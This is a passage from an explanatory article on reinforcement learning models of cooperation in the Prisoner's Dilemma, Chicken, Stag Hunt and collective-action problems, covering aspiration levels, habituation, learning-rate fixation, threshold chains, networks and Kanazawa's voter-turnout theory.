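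The low aspiration level hinders cooperation much less in Chicken and Stag Hunt, where greed and fear still cancel out and the SCE stays at 0.5. In Chicken, one-sided exploitation can delay cooperation, because the exploited player gets 1 and is almost satisfied with it, while the exploiter gets 4 and becomes much more likely to defect again. The lock-in rate falls to 0.83. In Stag Hunt, all pairs still lock in. Mutual defection barely disappoints the players, just as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but one round of mutual cooperation moves each player's probability of cooperating halfway to 1.

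### Aspirations that follow experience

These runs keep the aspiration level fixed, whereas people get used to what they receive. A pay rise may please someone for a few months and then seem normal. Psychologists call this habituation, a fading response to a repeated stimulus. Macy and Flache modelled it by letting each learner's aspiration level drift towards its recent payoffs. Masuda and Nakamura (2018), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, write the drift as

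new A = (1 − h) × A + h × payoff

Here h is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of habituation. At h = 0 the aspiration level never changes, and at h = 1 it always equals the last payoff.

Macy and Flache found that habituation destabilised cooperation and stabilised defection, even though it might seem to solve the problem of the window. With habituation, a learner that expects too much lowers its aspiration level after repeated disappointing payoffs, and a learner that expects too little raises it.

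The drift fails because it moves the aspiration level toward the payoff of whatever outcome the players settle on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, steady mutual cooperation gives a payoff of 3 and moves the aspiration level to 3, the top of the window, where further cooperation brings no reward. Steady mutual defection gives a payoff of 1 and moves the aspiration level to 1, the bottom of the window, where further defection brings no punishment. The aspiration level can be well inside the window while the players are still mixing their choices, but it moves to the edge once they settle.

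For example, take two learners with l = 0.5, h = 0.1, an aspiration level A of 2 and a 0.9 probability of cooperating. If A were fixed, each round of mutual cooperation would close a quarter of the remaining gap between that probability and 1. With habituation, A approaches 3 and the rewards shrink too quickly for the probability ever to exceed 0.989. The chance that one or both players defect is therefore at least 2 per cent in every round, so a defection is bound to come eventually.

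By then A is close to 3. The exploited player receives 0, the largest possible disappointment, and its probability of cooperating falls by half. The exploiter receives 4, which makes it more inclined to defect and raises its aspiration level to 3.1. If both players cooperate in the next round, the exploiter's payoff of 3, which used to satisfy it, is slightly disappointing.

Habituation stabilizes mutual defection in a similar way. Suppose A has fallen to 1.05 and both players cooperate with probability 0.05. With a fixed aspiration level, a long enough run of mutual defection would make them cooperative again. But with h = 0.1, the remaining disappointment fades so quickly that mutual defection alone can raise their probability of cooperating only to about 0.13.

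Flache and Macy extended the simulations with drifting aspirations to 500 rounds. Cooperation still emerged in all three games but soon broke down. Periods of cooperation were shortest in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and statistical tests confirmed the differences between the games.

Cooperation can recover from these breakdowns. If learners who have grown used to a payoff of 1 happen to cooperate at the same time, they find the payoff of 3 more rewarding than they would at A = 2. Flache and Macy contrast this with framing theory, in which people see a relationship partly through norms of solidarity and partly through the prospect of gain. Framing theory also predicts that repeated violations weaken cooperation, but it implies that the damage is irreversible beyond some point. Flache and Macy proposed laboratory experiments to test which prediction is correct.

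The simulations of Chicken showed no periods of stable mutual defection. Flache and Macy attribute this to the payoff from mutual defection, which is too painful in this game for players to get used to. The payoff for cooperating alone also makes mutual defection less stable in Chicken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, a player used to the 1 from mutual defection gets 0 if it tries cooperating alone, which discourages it from trying again. In Chicken, a player used to the 0 from mutual defection would get 1 for cooperating alone and become more inclined to cooperate.

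### When drifting aspirations do sustain cooperation

Masuda and Nakamura simulated Macy and Flache's model again with drifting aspirations, over 1,000 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. They tried a range of learning rates and speeds of habituation and found only some cooperation. It became much more common when they changed the stimulus to

s = tanh[β × (payoff − A)]

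The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The parameter β sets how strongly a learner reacts to a given gap between payoff and aspiration level, and there is no longer a separate learning rate. With a large β, even a modest gap produces a stimulus close to 1 or −1.

The learners start with an aspiration level of A = 2.25, the average of the four payoffs, and a 0.5 probability of cooperating. Under Macy and Flache's rule with l = 0.5, mutual cooperation in the first round raises this probability to 0.57, and even the maximum learning rate of 1 would raise it only to 0.64. With β = 3, mutual cooperation raises it to 0.99. Mutual defection raises it almost as high, because both players are disappointed and switch. If only one player cooperates, both become almost certain to defect in the next round, and that mutual defection leads both back to cooperation. The pair can therefore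 recover from a mistake within two rounds, before their aspiration levels have moved far.

Masuda and Nakamura found high levels of cooperation when β was above about 2.7 and habituation was not too fast. When habituation was very slow, with h below about 0.03, the aspiration level A did not settle within 1,000 rounds, and the outcome depended on where A started. Learners that started with A between P and R cooperated, but others often did not.

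Their results agree with an earlier mathematical analysis that they cite, by Posch and colleagues (1999). In that analysis, learners that always took their last payoff as their aspiration level had difficulty cooperating, but learners whose aspiration levels changed very slowly did cooperate, provided that the payoff for exploiting the other player was not too large. Macy and Flache's negative result on habituation thus depends on how quickly behaviour changes relative to aspirations. Their learners approach certainty in small steps, and the rewards fade before the learners reach it.

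### Limits of the simulations

Izquierdo and colleagues point out that both players in Macy and Flache's simulations always had the same payoffs, starting probability, learning rate and initial aspiration level. Real partners may differ, and one partner whose aspiration level is above the payoff for mutual cooperation is enough to prevent lasting cooperation. If one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma has A = 2 and the other has A = 3.5, mutual cooperation satisfies only the first, and the second keeps moving away from it.

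Masuda and Nakamura tested some pairs of players that differed. A learner with β = 3 and h = 0.3 mostly cooperated with partners that had similar values. It cooperated much less with partners that reacted weakly to their payoffs, but these partners did not exploit it. The learner earned more than 4.5 out of a possible 5 per round against a player that always cooperated. A learner that cooperates with similar learners may therefore take advantage of a more generous player.

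Every game used the same four payoffs, which made the three dilemmas easy to compare but meant that each appeared in only one version. The ranking of the games may not hold for other payoffs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 3.2, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.8, greed and fear add up to only 0.4. With A = 2, the SCE is 0.46, much closer to the value for Chicken than to the original 0.37. In a Stag Hunt where the exploited player gets −5 instead of 0, the average of the four payoffs falls to 0.75. Learners with this average as their aspiration level would be satisfied with mutual defection, so removing greed would no longer guarantee that they cooperate.

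Masuda and Nakamura varied the payoffs in their model by having each cooperator incur a cost to give the other player a larger benefit. Cooperation became nearly certain once the ratio of benefit to cost passed a threshold, and the threshold changed little as h rose to about 0.25. This result supports their version of the learning rule across a range of Prisoner's Dilemmas, but it does not test Macy and Flache's version.

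The lock-in rates also depend on the cut-off of 250 rounds and on fast learning, since slower learners need longer runs of matches. The learners have only two actions, so two players choosing at random will both cooperate in one round out of four. With ten actions each, such as ten possible prices, they would land on any particular pair only once in a hundred rounds.

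## Two-player simulations: learning rates and the power law of practice

The lock-in rates above come from fast learners, with a learning rate (l) of 0.5. Flache and Macy also simulated slow learners, with l = 0.05 and an aspiration level of 2, and gave them 1,000 rounds instead of 250. At the end, average cooperation was still at the self-correcting equilibrium (SCE) in all three games, which is about 37 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 50 per cent in Chicken and Stag Hunt. Slow learning prevented stochastic collusion even in Stag Hunt, where every fast pair had locked in.

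### Coordination complexity

Flache and Macy attribute this failure to coordination complexity, the number of matching moves in a row the players need before cooperation sustains itself. Smaller learning steps require a longer run. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with A = 2, each match closes a fraction l/2 of the gap between 1 and p, a learner's probability of cooperating. The table shows how many matches a pair needs to get from the SCE to p = 0.85, which the fast learners reached in five.

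| Learning rate | Matches needed in a row | Chance of such a run from the SCE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 in 17 |
| 0.25 | 11 | 1 in 400 |
| 0.05 | 57 | about 1 in 20 trillion |

The last figure somewhat overstates the difficulty, because an occasional mismatch sets a slow learner back only a little. At p = 0.85, a mismatch lowers p to 0.81 for a learner with l = 0.05 and to 0.42 for one with l = 0.5. Slow learners therefore don't need an unbroken run of matches, but matches must outnumber mismatches by a wide margin for a long time. At p = 0.6, a match raises p by 0.01 and a mismatch lowers it by 0.03. The pair needs three matches for every mismatch just to keep p at 0.6, where only 52 per cent of rounds produce a match.

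Slow learners in this game need far more than 1,000 rounds to reach stochastic collusion, and later simulations ran for up to two million. If people or programs learn in small steps, stochastic collusion under the Bush-Mosteller rule may take longer than any real relationship lasts. However, this conclusion assumes a constant learning rate, and the learning rate changes in the main rival to the Bush-Mosteller model.

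### Learning by adding up past payoffs

The rival Roth-Erev model, from *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995), gives each learner a number, called a propensity, for every available action. After each round, the learner adds its payoff to the propensity of the action it took and leaves the others unchanged. The probability of choosing an action is its propensity divided by the sum of all the propensities.

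*Learning Strict Nash Equilibria through Reinforcement* (Ianni, 2012) describes this as drawing a ball from an urn. Each colour stands for an action, and a player who draws a colour and earns 3 puts three more balls of that colour into the urn. Adding three balls changes the mix a lot when the urn holds ten balls but hardly at all when it holds a thousand.

Roth and Erev's original rule adds raw payoffs, so a positive payoff never counts as a disappointment. A learner using this rule resembles one with an aspiration level of 0, and finds mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma rewarding. A result by Ianni makes cooperation look even less likely. If all payoffs are positive and the players have been learning for long enough, a pair that comes close to a strict Nash equilibrium will settle there with a probability that approaches 1. In a strict Nash equilibrium, a player who switches actions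 alone earns less. Mutual defection is the only such equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The proof relies on the shrinking steps. As the urn fills, each lucky or unlucky round matters less, and the learners follow the average movement. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that movement leads away from cooperation, so one would expect shrinking steps to prevent stochastic collusion.

Flache and Macy's version avoids this result by adding up stimuli instead of raw payoffs. A payoff below the aspiration level then produces a negative stimulus, which removes balls from the urn. Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (1999), in *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs*, had already extended the model in a similar way. They measured each payoff against a reference point that moved with experience, and they set a minimum of 0.0001 for every propensity because a negative propensity would make no sense as part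 of a probability.

Past rewards reduce the effect of new ones. For example, suppose a learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma with A = 2 starts with a propensity of 1 for each action, and both players then cooperate in every round. Each round gives the learner a stimulus of +0.5.

| Rounds of mutual cooperation so far | Propensity to cooperate | Propensity to defect | Probability of cooperating | Share of the remaining distance to 1 that the next reward closes |
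|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.86 | 6.7% |
| 100 | 51 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.0% |

Under the Bush-Mosteller rule with l = 0.5, the last column would read 25 per cent in every row. The two rules are in fact closely related. If Q is the sum of the propensities before the round, the Roth-Erev update after a reward is

new p = p + (1 − p) × s / (Q + s)

This is the Bush-Mosteller update with 1/(Q + s) in place of l. In the example, the learning rate starts at 0.4 and falls to 0.05 after 35 rounds of mutual cooperation and to 0.02 after 100. A Roth-Erev learner therefore learns quickly at first and then slows down, provided that it is successful.

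### Practice and success

Roth and Erev designed their model to match two regularities from psychology. One was the law of effect. The other was the power law of practice, which they trace back to work by Blackburn in 1936: people improve quickly at first and then more slowly. If T is the time someone needs for a task and P is the number of times they have practised it, the data often fit a curve of the form

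T = a × P^(−b)

where a and b are constants. With b = 0.5, for example, a hundred repetitions cut the time to a tenth, and it takes another three hundred to halve it again.

In *Stochastic collusion and the power law of learning*, Flache and Macy attribute a different law to Roth and Erev, the "curious but plausible tendency for learning to diminish with success and intensify with failure". Blackburn's law concerns the amount of practice, whether it went well or badly. With raw positive payoffs the two laws are hard to tell apart, because every round adds something to the total and slows learning down. They separate once disappointments count as negative. A hundred disappointing rounds are a hundred rounds of practice, so by Blackburn's law they should slow learning. In Flache and Macy's law they speed it up, because they reduce the total that each new stimulus has to compete with. Flache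 and Macy knew of no established psychological basis for the second law. (Some pricing algorithms also become more settled with time, but there a preset schedule reduces experimentation, whether or not the results are good.)

Erev and colleagues provide mixed, indirect evidence on whether failure speeds up learning. They review an earlier experiment in which people guessed 500 times which of two events would happen, one of which occurred 70 per cent of the time. People who lost 4 points for a wrong guess and nothing for a correct one learned to pick the likelier event faster than people who earned 4 points for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. This fits the idea that failure speeds up learning, but the difference disappeared when Erev and colleagues moved the payoffs further from zero. Students who lost 2 points for a correct guess and 6 for a wrong one learned no faster than students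 who gained 6 for a correct guess and 2 for a wrong one, and both groups were about as slow as the earlier group that could only gain. If constant failure speeds up learning, the students who always lost should have learned faster, unless they soon stopped regarding a loss of 2 as a failure.

Erev and colleagues had to change their model to account for these results. In one new version, the learner forgets its past faster when its recent rewards or punishments are large compared with how much they vary. Steady success then speeds up forgetting just as steady failure does, which is not what Flache and Macy's law implies. Another version used averages instead of sums and fitted the guessing tasks better. An average also changes less with each new entry, whether the entries are good or bad, which is closer to Blackburn's law.

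A constant learning rate has some support too. Roth and Erev mention that the economist Brian Arthur used a closely related model with a constant rate and reported a good fit to choices recorded by Bush and Mosteller. Roth and Erev could hardly tell from their own data whether the rate was constant, since their subjects played each game only ten times. None of this evidence comes from a game like those Macy and Flache simulated. Izquierdo and colleagues point out that the games in which such learning models first did well were not social dilemmas where players could easily coordinate on mutual cooperation.

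### A general model with adjustable fixation

Since the psychology was unsettled, Flache and Macy built a general model with a parameter, fixation (f), that sets the strength of the effect. At f = 0, the size of a learning step doesn't depend on past success, and the model is Bush-Mosteller. At f = 1, it is a smoothed version of Roth-Erev, without the abrupt stop that a floor under the propensities creates. Values in between give past success and failure a weaker influence than at f = 1.

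They then ran a factorial experiment, varying several settings in combination instead of one at a time. The table compares lock-in rates without fixation and with f = 0.5 for fast learners (l = 0.5) near the two ends of the window of workable aspirations.

| Game | A = 1.05, f = 0 | A = 1.05, f = 0.5 | A = 2.95, f = 0 | A = 2.95, f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.997 |
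| Chicken | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0.997 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.932 |

Fixation reverses the effect of the aspiration level. Learners with an aspiration level just below the payoff for mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma were the least likely to lock in without fixation, but nearly all of them locked in with it. Learners with low aspiration levels never locked in with fixation, even in Stag Hunt.

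The Roth-Erev arithmetic suggests why. Random play yields an average of 2 per round, which is a success for a learner with A = 1.05 and gives an average stimulus of +0.32. If the learner's propensities start at 1 each, their sum grows from 2 to about 18 in 50 rounds, and its learning rate falls from about 0.4 to less than 0.06. These early chance successes slow learning while the players are still mixing their choices. To coordinate on a better outcome, they then need one of the long runs that slow learners hardly ever get.

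For a learner with A = 2.95, the same 2 per round is a failure, with an average stimulus of −0.32. This reduces a starting total of 2 to almost nothing in about six rounds, after which even a small reward can change the probabilities sharply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives a stimulus of 0.017, which would raise a Bush-Mosteller learner's probability of cooperating only from 0.5 to 0.504 if l = 0.5. But if failure has reduced both propensities to 0.01, the same stimulus raises the propensity to cooperate to 0.027 and the probability of cooperating to 0.73. Setting f = 0.5 weakens this effect but does not remove it.

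Repeated failure thus makes these learners learn fast, and coordination complexity falls. They keep making large, erratic changes until they happen to cooperate a few times in a row. Success then slows their learning while they are cooperating. The strongly reacting learners that Masuda and Nakamura simulated also cooperate because they abandon bad outcomes quickly, but they react just as strongly after a long success.

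Stag Hunt gained the least from fixation at A = 2.95 and ended slightly below the other two games. This may be because its reward for mutual cooperation is 4, much larger than in the other games. A few early successes could therefore slow learning before both players cooperate reliably.

Fixation also overcame the problem of small steps. With l = 0.05 and A = 2.95, setting f = 0.5 made lock-in within 1,000 rounds nearly certain. The failure of slow learners with A = 2 therefore applies to learners whose rate stays low regardless of outcomes. A low initial rate is much less of an obstacle if disappointment speeds up learning.

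The drawback of this solution is that it requires assumptions about two unobserved numbers instead of one. A pair's chance of cooperating now depends on both its aspiration level and its degree of fixation, f. The same value of f can make lock-in nearly certain or rule it out, depending on the aspiration level, so an observer who knew only that learning slows with success could not predict whether there would be more cooperation or less.

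### What one defection does to a long cooperation

Fixation also affects how well cooperation survives an accidental defection. A Bush-Mosteller punishment removes a fixed share of p, so it lowers p the most when p is close to 1. But under the Roth-Erev rule, a single bad round changes p little after a long record of success.

The next table compares the two rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma with A = 2. Both players start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating, cooperate for a number of rounds, and then one of them defects. The Bush-Mosteller learners have l = 0.5, and the Roth-Erev learners start with propensities of 1 and add up their stimuli as before.

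| Learning rule | Rounds of cooperation | Probability of cooperating before the defection | Victim's probability afterwards | Defector's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush-Mosteller | 1 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Bush-Mosteller | 10 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Bush-Mosteller | 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Roth-Erev | 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Roth-Erev | 10 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Roth-Erev | 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

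After a single round of cooperation, the victims react in much the same way under both rules, but after 100 rounds, the chance that both players cooperate in the next round drops to 25 per cent for the Bush-Mosteller pair and is still 94 per cent for the Roth-Erev pair.

The Roth-Erev pair's probability of cooperating, however, approaches 1 so slowly that after 100 rounds of mutual cooperation each player still defects about once in 50 rounds. A Bush-Mosteller pair that has cooperated for that long will almost certainly never defect again by chance. When a Roth-Erev player does defect, its chance of defecting again doubles from 1.9 to 3.8 per cent, because exploiting its partner brought it twice the stimulus of mutual cooperation. Cooperation can survive an isolated defection, but a series of them would gradually weaken it.

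This durability also requires a long memory. Roth and Erev considered a version of their model in which every propensity shrinks by 0.1 per cent per round. The total then stops growing once it reaches about 1,000 times the average payoff, and from then on each new payoff has roughly the same influence as the last. With faster forgetting, fixation can disappear. If the learner in the example forgot 20 per cent per round, each reward of 0.5 would raise its total from 2 to 2.5 and forgetting would bring it back to 2. Its learning rate for rewards would stay at 0.4, so a hundred rounds of success would protect cooperation no better than a few.

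Estimates from human play cover both possibilities. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games* fitted the broader family of rules mentioned earlier to three sets of experimental data and found that people generally carry between 80 and 100 per cent of an action's past score into the next round. At 100 per cent, past success can accumulate without limit, while at 80 per cent a payoff loses nearly nine tenths of its weight in ten rounds. The fitted model also gives some weight to the payoffs other actions would have earned, and it generally beat pure reinforcement learning, so perhaps neither rule in the table describes people well.

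Flache and Macy proposed a laboratory experiment to tell the models apart, based on how people react to a defection after a history of mutual cooperation. A longer history should make people react more strongly if they learn by the Bush-Mosteller rule, and less strongly if they fixate. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The sessions would not need to be very long, because after ten rounds of cooperation a defection should already lower the victim's probability of cooperating by about 0.49 under the Bush-Mosteller rule, compared with 0.02 under the other. The experiment would need many participants, since each reveals only a single choice after the defection and not a probability. It would also have to rule out reasoning about the partner, because someone who forgives a defection after a long cooperation may have concluded that it was a mistake.

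## Group simulations: thresholds and group size

Two learners are the smallest possible group, but a strike or protest needs many people. Macy had simulated larger groups of learners a decade before the two-player studies, in "Learning Theory and the Logic of Critical Mass" (1990) and "Chains of Cooperation" (1991).

In a group, the dilemma usually concerns a public good, such as a higher wage that a union wins for everyone in a factory by striking. Workers who stay out of the strike get the higher wage too, so each worker is tempted to "free ride" on the others. The economist Mancur Olson described this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) and argued that the temptation grows with the size of the group, because each contribution makes less difference. He concluded that groups need private rewards for contributors or penalties for free riders. In *Formal Models of Collective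 Action* (1993), Pamela Oliver explains that this cannot be the whole answer, because somebody has to pay for the rewards. Everyone benefits from that payment too, so it raises the same dilemma.

### Chance coordination in larger groups

Macy's learners are less likely to all make the same move in larger groups, even though they don't calculate whether their contribution matters. At the self-correcting equilibrium (SCE) of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate with probability 0.366 and have a 54 per cent chance of making the same move. With the same probability of cooperating, that chance falls to 11 per cent for five players and 1 per cent for ten. Nearly all of the matches among ten players would be joint defection, because all ten would cooperate in only one round in 23,000.

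Many public goods do not need everyone, however. The next table keeps the probability of 0.366 and shows how often enough members would contribute by chance. (The figure is only for illustration, since a group's own SCE depends on its payoffs.)

| Group size | Everyone contributes | At least half contribute | At least 30% contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004% | 28% | 77% |
| 100 | practically never | 0.4% | 93% |
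| 1,000 | practically never | practically never | practically always |

In a large group, lucky and unlucky choices cancel out, so the share of contributors stays close to 37 per cent. It typically differs from that figure by 15 percentage points in a group of ten and by 1.5 points in a group of 1,000. A larger group is therefore worse off if the good needs more than 37 per cent of people to contribute, and better off if it needs less.

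Payoffs may also change with group size, depending on what economists call jointness of supply. A good has high jointness if it costs the same however many people enjoy it, as a lighthouse does, and low jointness if people have to divide it up, like a cash prize. Oliver warns that modellers often build their conclusions about group size into their assumptions about payoffs. Dividing a payoff by the number of members makes larger groups do worse, while making it depend on the number of contributors makes them do better. One of her examples is a model by Natalie Glance and Bernardo Huberman, in which a group can stay in general defection or general cooperation for a long time before a chance alignment of choices suddenly switches it to the other. Their finding that large groups cooperate less follows from their decision to divide the total payoff by group size.

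### Learning to provide a public good

Macy's 1990 article took up the theory of critical mass, which Oliver and her colleague Gerald Marwell had developed in reply to Olson. The theory starts from the production function, which relates the number of contributions to the amount of the good. Macy used an S-shaped curve, on which the first and last contributions add little and those in the middle add a lot. On the lower part of the curve, each contribution makes the next more worthwhile. As Centola (2013) describes the argument, this can produce a bandwagon that mobilizes a large population. On the upper part, the good is nearly complete and people are again tempted to free ride.

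The two halves of the curve resemble games from the earlier sections. In *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory*, Oliver and Marwell report Douglas Heckathorn's finding that accelerating production functions create assurance games, such as Stag Hunt, while decelerating ones create Chicken. The Prisoner's Dilemma arises in a fairly small part of the range, where production functions are nearly straight lines.

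Someone still has to contribute first, giving something up and achieving almost nothing. Macy argued that life without the good can be bad enough to make people experiment. Most models of collective action assign inaction a neutral payoff of zero. Macy instead varied how well off the members were when nobody contributed, and let them learn by the Bush-Mosteller rule. According to Oliver, the outcome then depended on jointness. When jointness was low, contributing brought too little reward for anyone to repeat it. When it was high, it was virtually certain that enough members would eventually try contributing at the same time to carry the group past the critical-mass threshold.

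In a simplified example with invented numbers, ten people each gain 4 if at least five of them contribute, and nothing otherwise. Contributing reduces a person's payoff by 1, and everyone has an aspiration level of 2.

| Result | Contributor's payoff | Contributor's reaction | Free rider's payoff | Free rider's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than five contribute | −1 | Less likely to contribute | 0 | More likely to contribute |
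| Five or more contribute | 3 | More likely to contribute | 4 | Less likely to contribute |

Failure disappoints everyone and makes each member less likely to repeat what they just did. If learning is slow, repeated failure moves each member's chance of contributing towards 45 per cent, and at that level five or more of the ten contribute in about half of all rounds. A success then rewards all ten for what they just did, whether or not they contributed.

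Suppose the group grows to 20 and five contributors are still enough. With high jointness, everyone still gains 4, and the chance that at least five contribute rises to 98 per cent. With low jointness, the same total of 40 gives each person only 2. A contributor is left with 1 even when the group succeeds, so they never have a reason to continue.

In Macy's simulations, members at first alternated between contributing and holding back, and so shared the cost. As collective action kept succeeding, the group split into permanent contributors and permanent free riders. Neither side had reason to change, because even the contributors were much better off than at the start. In the example, every outcome with five or more contributors satisfies all ten people and is a self-reinforcing equilibrium (SRE). If exactly five contribute, it is also a Nash equilibrium, since a contributor who stopped would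 lose the good. If six or more contribute, any one of them could gain 1 by stopping, but satisfied learners do not look for such gains.

Stable cooperation in a group can therefore mean lasting exploitation, as in Chicken with an aspiration level below 1. At first, however, the division between contributors and free riders is insecure. A free rider's payoff of 4 exceeds the aspiration level by twice as much as a contributor's 3, so success reinforces free riding more strongly than contributing, and a group that has just succeeded may fall back below five contributors.

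Oliver and Marwell judged in 2001 that Macy's work had brought major advances. They valued two features more than the contrast between backward-looking learners and forward-looking calculators: the role of luck in getting several people to act at once, and the idea that dissatisfaction with the status quo drives people to experiment. They also raised the serious objection that Macy did not compare learners with rational actors on the same production function or report where on the S-shaped curve his groups ended up. This makes it very difficult to tell how much of the result comes from learning and how much from the shape of the curve. In the example above, rational players could also settle on five contributors, so learning would explain how the group found that outcome but not why it is stable.

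### Thresholds and chain reactions

In the example, each person decides without looking at the others, so five people have to contribute in the same round by coincidence. In a real protest, people often wait to see who else turns up. Granovetter (1978) modelled this behaviour by giving each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must take part before that person joins.

The standard illustration is a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 acts alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and the chain continues until all 100 have joined. Raising just one person's threshold from 1 to 2 would reduce participation from 100 people to one, because everyone except the first person would then need at least two others to act before joining.

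Oliver expects real thresholds to come in clusters with such gaps between them. But even a smooth distribution can produce a sudden jump. Granovetter found that a small change in the spread of thresholds could raise participation from about 6 per cent to nearly 100. For example, if thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 per cent, participation stops at about 4 per cent when the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, but almost everyone joins when it is 13. Oliver traced the effect to the people at the bottom of the curve who will act alone. In this example their share rises only from 1.9 to 2.7 per cent, but that is enough to bring in the people with the next-lowest thresholds, and then the large group in the middle.

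Granovetter's thresholds are fixed, so a chain that stops at a gap cannot restart. In "Chains of Cooperation", Macy let people learn their thresholds through reward and punishment. At first, acting brings little reward and hardly anyone acts. As the bad consequences of inaction accumulate, people become more willing to act with fewer companions, until the group reaches a critical state in which a single chance contribution can set off the rest. Learning can also close a gap in the thresholds. In the crowd that stopped after one person, the other 99 would be dissatisfied with the result of holding back, and the chain could resume once somebody's threshold fell to 1. But the person who acted alone was also disappointed and may no longer be willing to start.

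Thresholds reduce the number of coincidences that cooperation requires. If ten people must all contribute, and each does so independently with probability 0.366, all ten contribute in one round in 23,000. If instead only one person decides by chance, with the same probability, and the others have thresholds from 1 to 9, all ten contribute in 37 per cent of rounds. If each of the nine followers responds only 90 per cent of the time, all ten still contribute in 14 per cent of rounds.

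This gain in coordination depends on assuming that learners know more. The pairs in the earlier simulations did not know that another player existed, but a person with a threshold has to see how many others have contributed before deciding. The order of decisions therefore matters, and Macy compared groups whose members decided one after another with groups whose members decided independently and simultaneously.

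A chain reaction can also run backwards. If the starter in the group of ten drops out, the person who needs nine others sees only eight and stops. The person who needs eight then sees only seven, and so on until nobody is cooperating. If no threshold were higher than five, the other nine would carry on. How well cooperation survives a defection therefore depends on the highest thresholds in the group, even though its chance of starting depends on the lowest.

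Macy returned to the subject in 2020, when he and Evtushenko revised threshold models. They credit Granovetter with shifting attention from people's average interest in collective behaviour to how that interest is distributed. The distribution matters for predicting cooperation because two groups with the same average willingness can behave in opposite ways.

### Neighbourhoods and close ties

People usually see only a few of the others, which can make coordination easier. For example, suppose each person in a circle of 100 sees the two nearest people on either side and contributes if at least two of those four do. If two adjacent people contribute, the person beside them sees both and joins. The next person then sees two contributors as well, and contributions spread around the circle until everyone has joined.

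Suppose that each person has a 5 per cent chance of contributing spontaneously. Two contributors up to four places apart are enough to start the chain, because someone between or beside them sees both. The circle has about a 55 per cent chance of containing at least one such pair. If everyone could see the whole group and still waited for half of the others, cooperation would need about 50 spontaneous contributors to start, which would practically never happen. Small neighbourhoods make cooperation more likely because two nearby contributors anywhere in the circle can start it. The neighbourhoods must overlap for cooperation to spread. If the circle were divided into 20 separate groups of five, cooperation would stop at the edge of the group where it began.

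Adding ties can make it harder for cooperation to spread. If everyone in the circle also watched two distant people and still waited for half of those they watched to contribute, two neighbouring contributors would no longer be enough to persuade the person beside them, who would see only two contributors out of six. Siegel likewise finds in *Social Networks and Collective Action* that the effects of group size and weak ties depend on the network's structure and on what motivates its members.

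Chwe (1996), in *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, studied people who are more sophisticated than Macy's learners and use a network to tell each other their thresholds. Someone willing to act if three others do may still stay home because they don't know whether those three are willing, or whether those three know that others are willing too. Cliques, in which everyone is connected to everyone else, solve this problem by giving their members common knowledge of one another's thresholds. Chwe also found that spreading strongly committed people across a network can help collective action, but spreading them too thinly can harm it. He concluded that the classic bandwagon models overstate how fragile collective action is.

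Organizers can also get a group to cooperate without relying on chance. Oliver, Marwell and a colleague simulated groups of 400 in which an organizer bore the cost of contacting people and arranging a joint contribution. Oliver and Marwell recount that centralized networks helped when members differed in interest and resources, because the organizer was then more likely to know the few people who could contribute a lot. Unlike stochastic collusion, this mechanism requires someone to plan.

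Dense networks can also divert effort from the common goal. In a 1996 study, Flache and Macy simulated groups whose members could contribute to a public good and give each other approval. Pairs of members learned to exchange approval whether or not they contributed. Coordination complexity, which also held back slow learners, explains this result. An exchange of approval needs only two people to cooperate at the same time, while the public good needs many, so learners discover the exchange first. Once two people are satisfied with it, neither has much reason to withhold approval if the other free rides. The simulations count against the common view that cohesion makes groups better at collective action, at least where approval is the main way of enforcing contributions.

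### Voter turnout

Elections are an extreme case of large group size. One vote hardly ever decides a national election, so a rational citizen who finds voting even slightly inconvenient should stay at home, yet millions vote. Kanazawa (2000), in *A new solution to the collective action problem*, applied Macy's work to this puzzle. In his theory, citizens respond to whether their candidate won, not to whether their own vote caused the result. They become more likely to repeat what they did, whether voting or abstaining, if their candidate wins, and less likely if the candidate loses. An abstainer whose candidate loses therefore becomes more likely to vote.

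Kanazawa tested this "win-stay, lose-shift" pattern on the General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans, and reported that turnout followed it, especially when there was no strong third-party candidate. His earlier test, published in 1998, used the American National Election Studies, in which researchers checked people's claims about voting against official records. According to graduate students' notes preserved in Wikisum's *Kanazawa*, the General Social Survey data covered 1973 to 1993, and the 1998 result would not have held if he had relied on self-reported voting. This is a serious weakness in the later test, which relied on self-reports.

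Martin and Shieh reanalysed the survey in 2003 and found no evidence for the theory. They blamed the original result on irregularities in the coding of the data, described any learning effects as apparently small, and asked why those effects should be strongly reversed in elections with a third party. Kanazawa replied that recoding a large data set can make any finding disappear and that the 1998 test was free of the problems they raised. He also cited a German survey in which 3,234 people rated their personal influence on politics through voting on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.99, and only 5.7 per cent chose 1, the realistic answer. The German survey supports his premise that voters overestimate their influence, but it doesn't show that they change their behaviour after winning or losing, a claim that rests mainly on the 1998 test.

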